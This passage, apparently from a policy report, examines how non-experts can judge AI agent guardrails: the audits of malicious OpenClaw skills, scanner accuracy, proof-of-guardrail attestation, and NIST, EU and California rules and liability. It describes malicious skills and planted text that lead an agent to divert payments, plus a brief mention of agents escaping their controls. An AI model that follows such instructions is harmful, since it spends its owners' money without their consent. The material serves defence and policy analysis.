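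Even for ordinary software, the link between Scorecard results and security is hard to demonstrate. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), Zahan and colleagues used the scores of packages from two large registries to predict how many vulnerabilities outsiders had reported. The scores explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, probably because well-run, popular projects attract more people who look for faults. A high score may still help an owner guess whether anyone will fix a reported fault.

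The value of a curated list depends on what the curator checked. The Agent Security Index (2026) describes itself as independent and covers 102 tools. Its curator checks each listing against the vendor's website, which can confirm that a product exists and what the vendor claims for it. In November 2026, all 17 entries in its category for prompt injection firewalls and guardrails were labeled "Lab: pending". They included LLM Guard, which its developers had stopped maintaining in July, and Vigil, whose code had last changed in January 2024. Both facts appear in the index, but someone who only heard that a tool was on an independent list could easily assume that somebody had tested it.

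### OpenClaw's store

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that went viral in early 2026 and soon had more than 160,000 GitHub stars. Its users add abilities by installing "skills", which are mostly written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts attached. They can get skills from ClawHub, a public store.

A skill works with the agent's powers, so a malicious one can act through any account the agent is logged in to, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. A skill advertised as sorting the plumber's invoices, for example, could also pay someone else.

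At first, almost anyone could publish a skill. The security company Snyk (2026) found that publishing required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, and that there was no security review. Users had to judge skills mainly by their descriptions, publishers and download counts.

A download counter records requests for a file, and a script can repeat those requests thousands of times. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this by pushing the count for a harmless test skill above 4,000, and developers in seven countries installed it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that real attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. The evidence for this is weaker, because Koi (2026), the security company that uncovered the main campaign, describes lookalike names and professional documentation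 but no inflated counts.

A publisher's history can also mislead users. Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* identified 14 accounts that published malicious skills and concluded that attackers had probably taken over several of these accounts from legitimate developers. One account was created in 2016 and had uploaded both clean and malicious skills.

Most skills on ClawHub have no community feedback. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined 65,175 skills that were listed there in June 2026, and 78% had neither a star nor a comment. The top 10% had received 47% of all downloads. Download counts were associated with whether a skill was still listed in July, but the direction of the association reversed among skills created by late March. Skills can disappear for reasons other than security, so this isn't a direct test of safety, but it is a reason to be wary of fixed rules such as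 "install only skills with 1,000 downloads".

### Why the audits gave such different numbers

In early 2026 several teams tried to count the dangerous skills. Koi, Snyk and the antivirus company Bitdefender (in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*) each published an audit. *ClawdPwned*, a paper for a workshop at the ICLR machine learning conference, presented another. The headline results ranged from about 2% to 37%.

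| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, about 1 February | 2,857, then the whole store | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi, update of 16 February | More than 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Bitdefender, first week of February | Number not given | Malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| Snyk, 5 February | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
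| Snyk, same skills | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk, same skills | 3,984 | Malicious, confirmed by a person | 76 (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned*, early 2026 | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |

Different definitions explain the largest gap. Snyk's 37% includes skills whose honest authors had handled passwords carelessly or told the agent to read untrusted websites. In a separate post, Snyk (2026) counted 283 skills that exposed credentials and said they were not malware. Snyk's reviewers confirmed 1.9% of skills as malicious, the same share as in *ClawdPwned*.

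Flawed skills were soon being counted as malicious. Snyk's headline referred to "1467 Malicious Payloads", although the article gives that number for skills with any flaw. *SoK* (2026), a research survey of agent skills, then gave 36.8% as the rate of malicious skills, about 19 times the share Snyk had confirmed as malicious.

Copies of the same attack explain much of the remaining difference. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to what appeared to be a single campaign. Without that campaign, it would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.2%. Bitdefender linked 199 malicious skills to one account and 354 to another. One person's mass upload, or the store's removal of the copies, could therefore greatly change the percentage an audit finds.

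The date also matters because the store was growing quickly. According to Snyk, developers were submitting fewer than 50 skills a day in mid-January and more than 500 a day by early February. Koi had reported its findings to ClawHub by the time it published them, so removals may partly explain why Snyk confirmed so few malicious skills (76) a few days later. Only 8 of them were still available when Snyk published its article.

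The samples are also hard to compare. Bitdefender did not give the total number of skills behind its 17% figure. Its later advisory reported almost 900 malicious skills, or nearly 20% of packages, which implies a total of about 4,500. Snyk said in one place that its 3,984 skills came from ClawHub and a second store, skills.sh, and in another that they made up all of ClawHub.

*ClawdPwned* judged skills against OWASP's list of risks for language models. One of its "likely malicious" examples collects a user's card details and makes purchases on its own, which some people might call reckless rather than malicious. The abstract also says 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information. No whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage, so it must come from a different count.

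Koi, Bitdefender and Snyk all promoted their own scanners in the articles that reported their results, so they had some reason to prefer alarming numbers. The percentages also don't measure a particular user's chance of installing malware, because users don't choose skills at random. Snyk's scanner found no critical flaws in the top 100 skills on skills.sh. That suggests popularity can help predict whether a skill contains malware, though Snyk assumed from the start that those 100 skills were legitimate.

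### Did scanning make the store safer?

OpenClaw first responded by working with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and other security tools. According to *SoK*, the service checked published skills against known malware, used a language model to analyse their behaviour and rescanned them daily. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet".

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes more checks that ClawHub had added by the end of May. A second scanner searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and a third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, examines a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. A language model then uses all three results to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub had also proposed signing approved skills but had not yet done so.

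Of 67,453 skills, the system labelled 206 malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (38%). The 0.3% is far below Koi's 12%, but scanning may not be the reason. Researchers confirmed each of Koi's findings, whereas the later labels came from an automated system that may have missed many malicious skills. The store was also about 24 times as large, so the same number of malicious skills would have been a much smaller share. If 38% of skills carry a warning, users will probably learn to ignore it, as many do with permission prompts.

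The three scanners seldom flagged the same skills. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 82% had a flag from only one, and 468 had flags from all three. Of the 206 skills whose final verdict was malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that such disagreement is expected because VirusTotal looks for malware in files and SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive powers. That is plausible, but the comparison can't show which scanner was right, because the final verdicts depended partly on the scanners' results.

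Xiong and Zhang provide better evidence because they compared the scanners with human judgement. Two people with security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scan results, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 69 skills needed human review. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that the best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that needed review and the worst flagged 22%.

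These rates may not hold for the whole store. The researchers drew the 180 skills from only 276 whose exact files they could recover, and the reviewers looked for privacy and financial concerns as well as malware. Still, the rates give a rough idea of how much a clean scan should reassure users. Suppose 10% of skills need human review and a scanner never flags the others. A clean result from the best scanner would lower the chance that a skill needs review from 10% to about 4%, and a clean result from the worst would lower it only to 8%.

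*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) advises people to install skills only from ClawHub and to add Skill Vetter, a scanner that is itself a ClawHub skill. This is a sensible first filter, but the malicious skills in Koi's February update included fake security scanners, so a novice who searches ClawHub for protection still has to work out which skills are safe.

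### A table that experts withdrew

One remedy is for experts to compress what they know into a table that anyone can read. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) tried this for messaging apps in November 2014 with its Secure Messaging Scorecard. It gave each app a tick or a cross for seven questions:

- Does the app encrypt messages in transit?
- Does it encrypt them so that the provider can't read them?
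- Can users verify who their contacts are?
- Do past messages stay secure if someone steals the keys?
- Is the code open to independent review?
- Have the developers documented the security design properly?
- Has anyone independent audited the code recently?

Six products received all seven ticks. Critics objected that the table gave every tick the same visual weight, although an app whose provider can read messages has a much bigger problem than one with incomplete documentation. Some ticks also recorded an activity rather than its result. For the last question, a named outsider had to confirm that an audit had taken place, but the findings could remain secret, so an app could earn the tick even if the audit had found serious faults.

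Telegram's optional "secret chats" later also received all seven ticks. In 2015 the cryptographers Jakob Jakobsen and Claudio Orlandi showed that Telegram's custom encryption failed a standard definition of security, though they did not find a way to read people's messages. The table had no criterion for the quality of the encryption.

Lay readers also drew conclusions EFF hadn't intended. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (2017), Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 60 people about secure messaging and studied how people understood the scorecard. Participants didn't understand the difference between the scorecard's first two questions. They also saw open code, documentation and audits as weaknesses because they believed security depends on secrecy, so a tick for any of these could steer them away from a safer app.

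EFF marked the scorecard as out of date. In March 2018 it said that the format had oversimplified a complicated question and that no app was best for everyone. Instead of a new ranking, it published explanations of what to consider. Guardrails are hard to rank for the same reason, because the better choice depends on how much the owner could lose. Explanations avoid false precision, but they leave much of the evaluation to people who wanted a table because they couldn't evaluate the tools themselves.

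### Is the approved guardrail the one running?

Even if stars, downloads, badges or scans lead users to a good guardrail, their agent may run without it or with an altered version. Users who run the agent on their own computers can use software to compare the installed files with the published release. When someone else runs the agent, as with a bill-paying bot on a messaging app, users can't make this comparison and have to trust the operator.

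Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a technical solution. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The process has five steps:

1. The developer places the open-source guardrail in the protected area, inside a small public program that all of the agent's messages must pass through.
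2. The protected area computes a hash of that program, which serves as its fingerprint.
3. The developer loads the private agent, whose instructions can stay secret.
4. When the agent answers a user, the protected area signs a statement that contains the program's fingerprint and a second hash, computed from the user's message and the agent's response.
5. The user's software checks the signature and compares both hashes with the ones it expects.

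If the checks succeed, the user knows that this exact program handled this message and produced this response. The researchers altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in 100, and the checks detected every change. Running the agent this way made it about a third slower. The server cost about $138 a month instead of $7.50.

The proof shows that a guardrail ran, not that it worked. In the researchers' own test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof would be equally valid for the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer can also download the same guardrail and practise getting past it. If a developer loaded Microsoft's toolkit without any rules, its engine would allow everything, and the system could still correctly certify that the engine had checked the payment.

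Users still have to trust the cloud provider, Amazon in this case, to run the protected area honestly, and trust that the public program has no flaw that lets the agent get around the guardrail. In the experiment, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the proof covered the program's request to that service but not the model that answered it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

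Finally, somebody has to tell the user's software which fingerprint to expect. The researchers recommend that users ask for proof of a "best-practice" guardrail, and they describe choosing one as a community process that draws on research, shared benchmarks and red-team results. The proof can confirm that an agent uses the guardrail the community chose, but it can't make up for a bad choice.

### What a safe signal would need

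Non-experts can safely use a signal only if it records the result of a test against the threat that worries them. For the imaginary guardrail from the red-team example, a label could read: "Independent testers tried 400 times to make release 2.3.1 pay the wrong account, and succeeded 14 times. The agent paid 91 of 100 genuine bills with the guardrail and 96 without it." Most people could understand this without knowing what a false positive rate is, and weigh the two kinds of failure for themselves.

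The guardrail's developer must not be able to issue the label or buy a good result. The label should link to the full report so that experts can check it for everyone else. It should apply only to the release and settings the testers used. The owner's software could compare the installed guardrail with that release and those settings, and remove the label after an update or if no rules are loaded. If nobody has tested a guardrail, the label should read "not tested", because users may mistake a blank space or a clean scan for a good result.

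Someone also has to test the label itself, as Xiong and Zhang did with ClawHub's scanners. If guardrails with good labels fail about as often as those without, the issuer should withdraw the label.

Until such labels exist, the signals that are easier to check are more useful for rejecting a guardrail than for choosing one. A notice that the developers have stopped maintaining it, a malware warning or a week-old publisher account is a good reason to look elsewhere, and few developers would fake one about their own product. A rival might make false reports, but an owner who rejects a good guardrail by mistake can usually find another. Trusting a bad one because it has thousands of stars could do much more harm.

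## Who has the authority to call a community practice the standard?

Anyone can publish a test result or a label for a guardrail, but nobody has to act on it. A practice gains authority when people adopt it voluntarily, a formal standards body writes it down, a contract or insurance policy requires it, or the law gives it some effect.

| Source of authority | Who decides | What someone risks by ignoring it | How quickly it can change |
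|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary adoption | Maintainers and users | Losing users or contributors | Within days |
| Formal standards body | Committees of experts, often from industry | Being unable to claim conformity | Usually over several years |
| Contract or insurance | Buyers, platforms and insurers | Losing a sale, a licence or a payout | Often at each renewal |
| Law | Legislators, regulators and courts | Fines or having to pay damages | Slowly, unless the law refers to a document that others update |

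### From a volunteers' guide to a state law

A practice can acquire these kinds of authority one after another. In the early 2000s, OWASP's volunteers wrote a free guide to building secure web applications. The major card companies then created a security standard for payment cards, PCI DSS, which shops must follow under their contracts with banks. Early versions required shops to develop web applications according to secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's. In 2009, Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS.

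The Nevada law gave shops some legal certainty, because a business that complies doesn't owe damages for a data breach unless it caused the breach through gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The law refers to the current version of the standard, so it isn't tied to the rules of 2009. But this also lets a private council founded by card companies change what the law requires, and the people who wrote the original advice have no special say in those changes.

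Formal standards bodies can lag behind the communities they draw on. SPDX, a format for listing a program's components, came from a Linux Foundation project. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted version 2.2.1 in 2021. When the community released version 3.0 in April 2024, the international standard still described 2.2.1. Such a delay is a nuisance for a file format, but it might leave a guardrail standard requiring protection mainly against attacks that are no longer used.

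Insurers can move faster because their policies usually run for a year and their own money is at stake. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a company's cyber policy, saying the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The two sides agreed to cancel it. An insurer could similarly require companies to set spending limits on their agents as a condition of cover. But insurers need data on past losses to choose the right conditions, and such data is scarce for agents. They also have little reason to care about losses their policies don't cover.

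### What has NIST said about agent security?

NIST can't order a private company to install a guardrail. Its influence comes from others adopting its guidance or making it compulsory. In 2015, for example, it published security requirements for sensitive government information held by contractors. The US Defense Department then used its contracts to require companies handling such information to meet those requirements by the end of 2017.

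On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began asking for advice through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Among other questions, it asked how to limit and monitor what an agent can access. NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and best practices.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), published by the Technology Policy Institute, reviewed more than 80 substantive comments. The most common request, made by Amazon, Microsoft and others, was that NIST add material on agents to its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. This would spare companies duplicate work, but those frameworks address organisations with security staff, so a household would still need someone to interpret them. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents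 computing researchers, asked for investment in research on effective guardrails, including ones that could withstand attacks by agents. Its request suggests that researchers don't think the community already has a guardrail ready to standardise.

CAISI published its own summary in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help people share information and promote standards.

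NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a broader programme that the agency had launched in February. Under it, NIST holds technical meetings and writes voluntary guidelines for industry-led standards. The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source projects, including the protocols agents use. NIST also develops security evaluations, partly to support "consumer comparison". These evaluations could help the owner of the bill-paying assistant far more directly than another framework, if NIST or someone else publishes results for named products.

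On 27 October, NIST published its most specific advice, ten design principles for managing agents' identities. The principles drew on more than 600 responses to a February concept paper, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). An agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. People should be involved when the stakes rise. Developers should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. For example, planted text might lead an assistant to attempt a payment to a new account, but the assistant shouldn't be able to add that account to the approved list.

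NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". It evidently uses the word more narrowly than many developers do, because its principles require permission limits and fixed access rules, which those developers would also call guardrails. The advice is consistent with the adaptive tests, in which attackers often got past detectors. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a detailed practice guide.

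Later guidance is also voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for developers whose agents escape their controls during training or testing. Members of a NIST consortium reviewed the practices.

### How the EU turns a standard into a legal presumption

The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A high-risk system must, for example, be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail in four steps:

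1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard.
2. Their committees, made up largely of experts from companies, national standards bodies and research institutes, draft it and put it out for comment.
3. National standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission checks whether it covers the legal requirements.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

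A company that follows the published standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it has to show in another way that it meets those requirements, which is usually more work and less certain.

The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard required a company to keep logs of an agent's payments, following it would not create a presumption that the agent resists planted instructions. The presumption also doesn't always mean that an outsider has tested the system, because the Act lets companies assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves.

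In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. None of the ten was devoted to agents or their guardrails, but several would still affect them. The Act's cybersecurity rules mention inputs designed to make a model err, a description that fits prompt injection, and its human oversight rules mention people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A standard on these subjects could therefore require a company to control such risks, but the company would probably still choose its own guardrails.

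The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the EU later postponed the duties the standards were meant to support. Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to use the finished standards, but it also extends the period in which community guidance has no official European counterpart.

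A personal assistant that pays household bills isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not normally apply to it. Its developer could follow the standards anyway, but wouldn't get the legal benefit that makes companies take them seriously.

### California's rules for AI auditors

California has chosen to regulate the people who judge AI systems before specifying how the systems must perform. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this in September 2026.

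The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider existing standards and best practices, including those of standards bodies and independent experts, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. A community's guardrail tests could enter the criteria this way.

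The company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The verifier must be free of the company's control, and the state can suspend or remove a verifier for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. These rules address bribery and direct pressure better than the incentive of repeat business, because a verifier who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

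Nobody has to hire a verifier to develop or run an AI system in California. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The law also states that the published criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a much stronger reason to take part. According to a digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption. In the final law, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can cite a good audit in its defense, but an injured customer could presumably cite an audit whose warnings the developer had ignored.

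The change reduces the reward for good testing, so fewer companies may pay for it. But a presumption of reasonable care would have shifted much of the risk of a weak certificate to the people the system harmed. The final wording seems better suited to the present evidence, because testers disagree about how to measure guardrails, and a guardrail with a serious weakness can still pass a static test.

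The companion law, AB 1405, covers audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and people can report misconduct to the state. Someone who tests a free guardrail out of curiosity would not need to register, because they aren't auditing legal compliance for someone else.

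Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist. Community practice can therefore directly shape legal work, even if nobody has tested the practice well. If no suitable standard exists for an agent, the auditor has more freedom to choose a method.

The audit report has to include the results, any faults, possible remedies and important gaps in the evidence, but it goes to the audited company, and the law does not require publication. The public register will show which standards each auditor uses and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. A casual user could check there whether an auditor is registered, but not whether a particular guardrail had passed.

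### Can a company defend itself by following custom?

Suppose an AI assistant's owner loses $5,000 to a diverted payment and sues the company that ran the assistant. The company says it used the same confirmation prompt as its competitors. The owner replies that a free policy engine could have blocked payments to unapproved accounts. In a US negligence case, the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care.

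Either side in a lawsuit can use common practice as evidence of whether a company took reasonable care, but that evidence doesn't settle the case. A company that followed common practice can argue that careful people in its position made the same choice, and one that departed from it may have to explain why.

The best-known authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a US appeal court decision from 1932. In March 1928, two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs had heard storm warnings by radio and taken shelter. The tugs' owner could argue that few operators supplied receivers to their crews, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs responsible. A suitable receiver was cheap and would have given the crews the warning. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly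 lagged" in adopting such devices.

In 1947, Hand expressed the underlying comparison as a formula. A failure to take a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss.

This is much like deciding whether a user should pay for an audit, except that a company can count the losses of all its customers. Suppose it runs assistants for 10,000 people, and one in 1,000 loses $5,000 a year to a diverted payment. Its customers lose $50,000 a year in total, and an approved-account rule that prevents 80% of this would save them $40,000. If the rule costs $20,000 a year, including the time customers spend approving accounts, leaving it out looks careless even if every competitor leaves it out too.

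Judges rarely have such precise numbers, and they decide after the harm has happened, when it may look more predictable than it was. In 1992 the legal scholar Richard Epstein criticised *The T.J. Hooper* and argued that custom should carry much more weight between parties who deal with each other by choice. In his view, customers who want more protection can pay for it, so common practice should reflect a sensible balance of cost and risk. This argument is weaker for guardrails because casual users mostly judge them on convenience, so competition may make convenient but weak guardrails the custom.

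Courts sometimes defer to custom. Courts in many US states, for example, have traditionally judged doctors by the accepted practice of their profession. Doctors have formal training, licences and a long record of results behind their practices, while developers have been working on agent guardrails for only a few years.

Published tests can matter in court as much as published recommendations. If researchers have shown that a detector fails against adaptive attackers, a company that relied on it alone will find it harder to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. The owner's lawyer could also quote NIST's statement that guardrails alone are insufficient. The result would still be uncertain because the company's terms of service may limit its liability, and many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

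### Who would certify a volunteer project?

Unlike informal consensus, a certificate could give users of a free guardrail a named organisation that has checked a stated claim and can lose its accreditation for checking it badly. Volunteers could rarely pay for this. If each certification cost $50,000, the price used earlier for a security audit, twelve monthly releases would cost $600,000 a year.

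Companies that build products on the guardrail are better placed to pay for an assessment, and they will have a legal reason to do so from 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including open-source ones. The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or other third parties can have open-source software assessed. Several companies could share the cost of one assessment if they can overcome the incentive each has to let the others pay.

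Volunteers would have good reason to refuse if certification made them liable for losses. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranties, and a signed promise about performance could weaken that protection. EU law largely exempts volunteers. Under the AI Act, a company that makes a high-risk system generally needs written agreements with its suppliers, but people who publish free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, exclude open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that puts the software in its own product can be liable for defects. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a diverted payment probably wouldn't be covered.

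The certifier might be liable too. In 1969 a California appeal court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had endorsed the shoes with its seal. The risk of such lawsuits encourages certifiers to test carefully, but it also raises the price of certification and may lead them to promise very little.

New versions cause the most difficulty. NIST's programme for validating cryptographic software, which many federal buyers require, approves a specific version. In December 2013, OpenSSL's developers announced that their validated software's implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG, a discredited random number generator, had a bug that made it unusable. It had passed the official tests. The developers decided not to fix it, partly because any change to validated code would take considerable money and effort. Nobody seems to have been relying on the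 component, so little harm resulted, but the same incentive could delay an urgent repair.

Suppose a guardrail has a new release every month, and its maintainers submit one release a year for a certification that takes four months. The newest certified release would be between 4 and 16 months old. Users would have to choose between a certified version with known faults and a fixed version that isn't certified. Informal consensus avoids this delay, because a maintainer can warn everyone and publish a fix on the same day. But people may keep recommending the guardrail after a new release has broken it.

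Certifiers could limit the problem by certifying narrow claims that software can recheck at every release. For example, they could certify that a policy engine blocks every payment when it has no rules loaded. An independent body could run the test automatically and withdraw the certificate if a release failed. A classifier's certificate should expire quickly and cover only the tested version. For a volunteer project, certifying a few exact claims and leaving the rest to open testing seems more realistic than certifying the whole guardrail.

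When a company runs the agent, certifying its complete system makes more sense than certifying the volunteers' guardrail, because the company chooses the settings, earns the revenue and can compensate customers. Owners who install a free guardrail on their own computers have no such company to rely on, so a foundation or public agency would have to pay for the tests. If the guardrail failed, the owner would probably still bear the loss.
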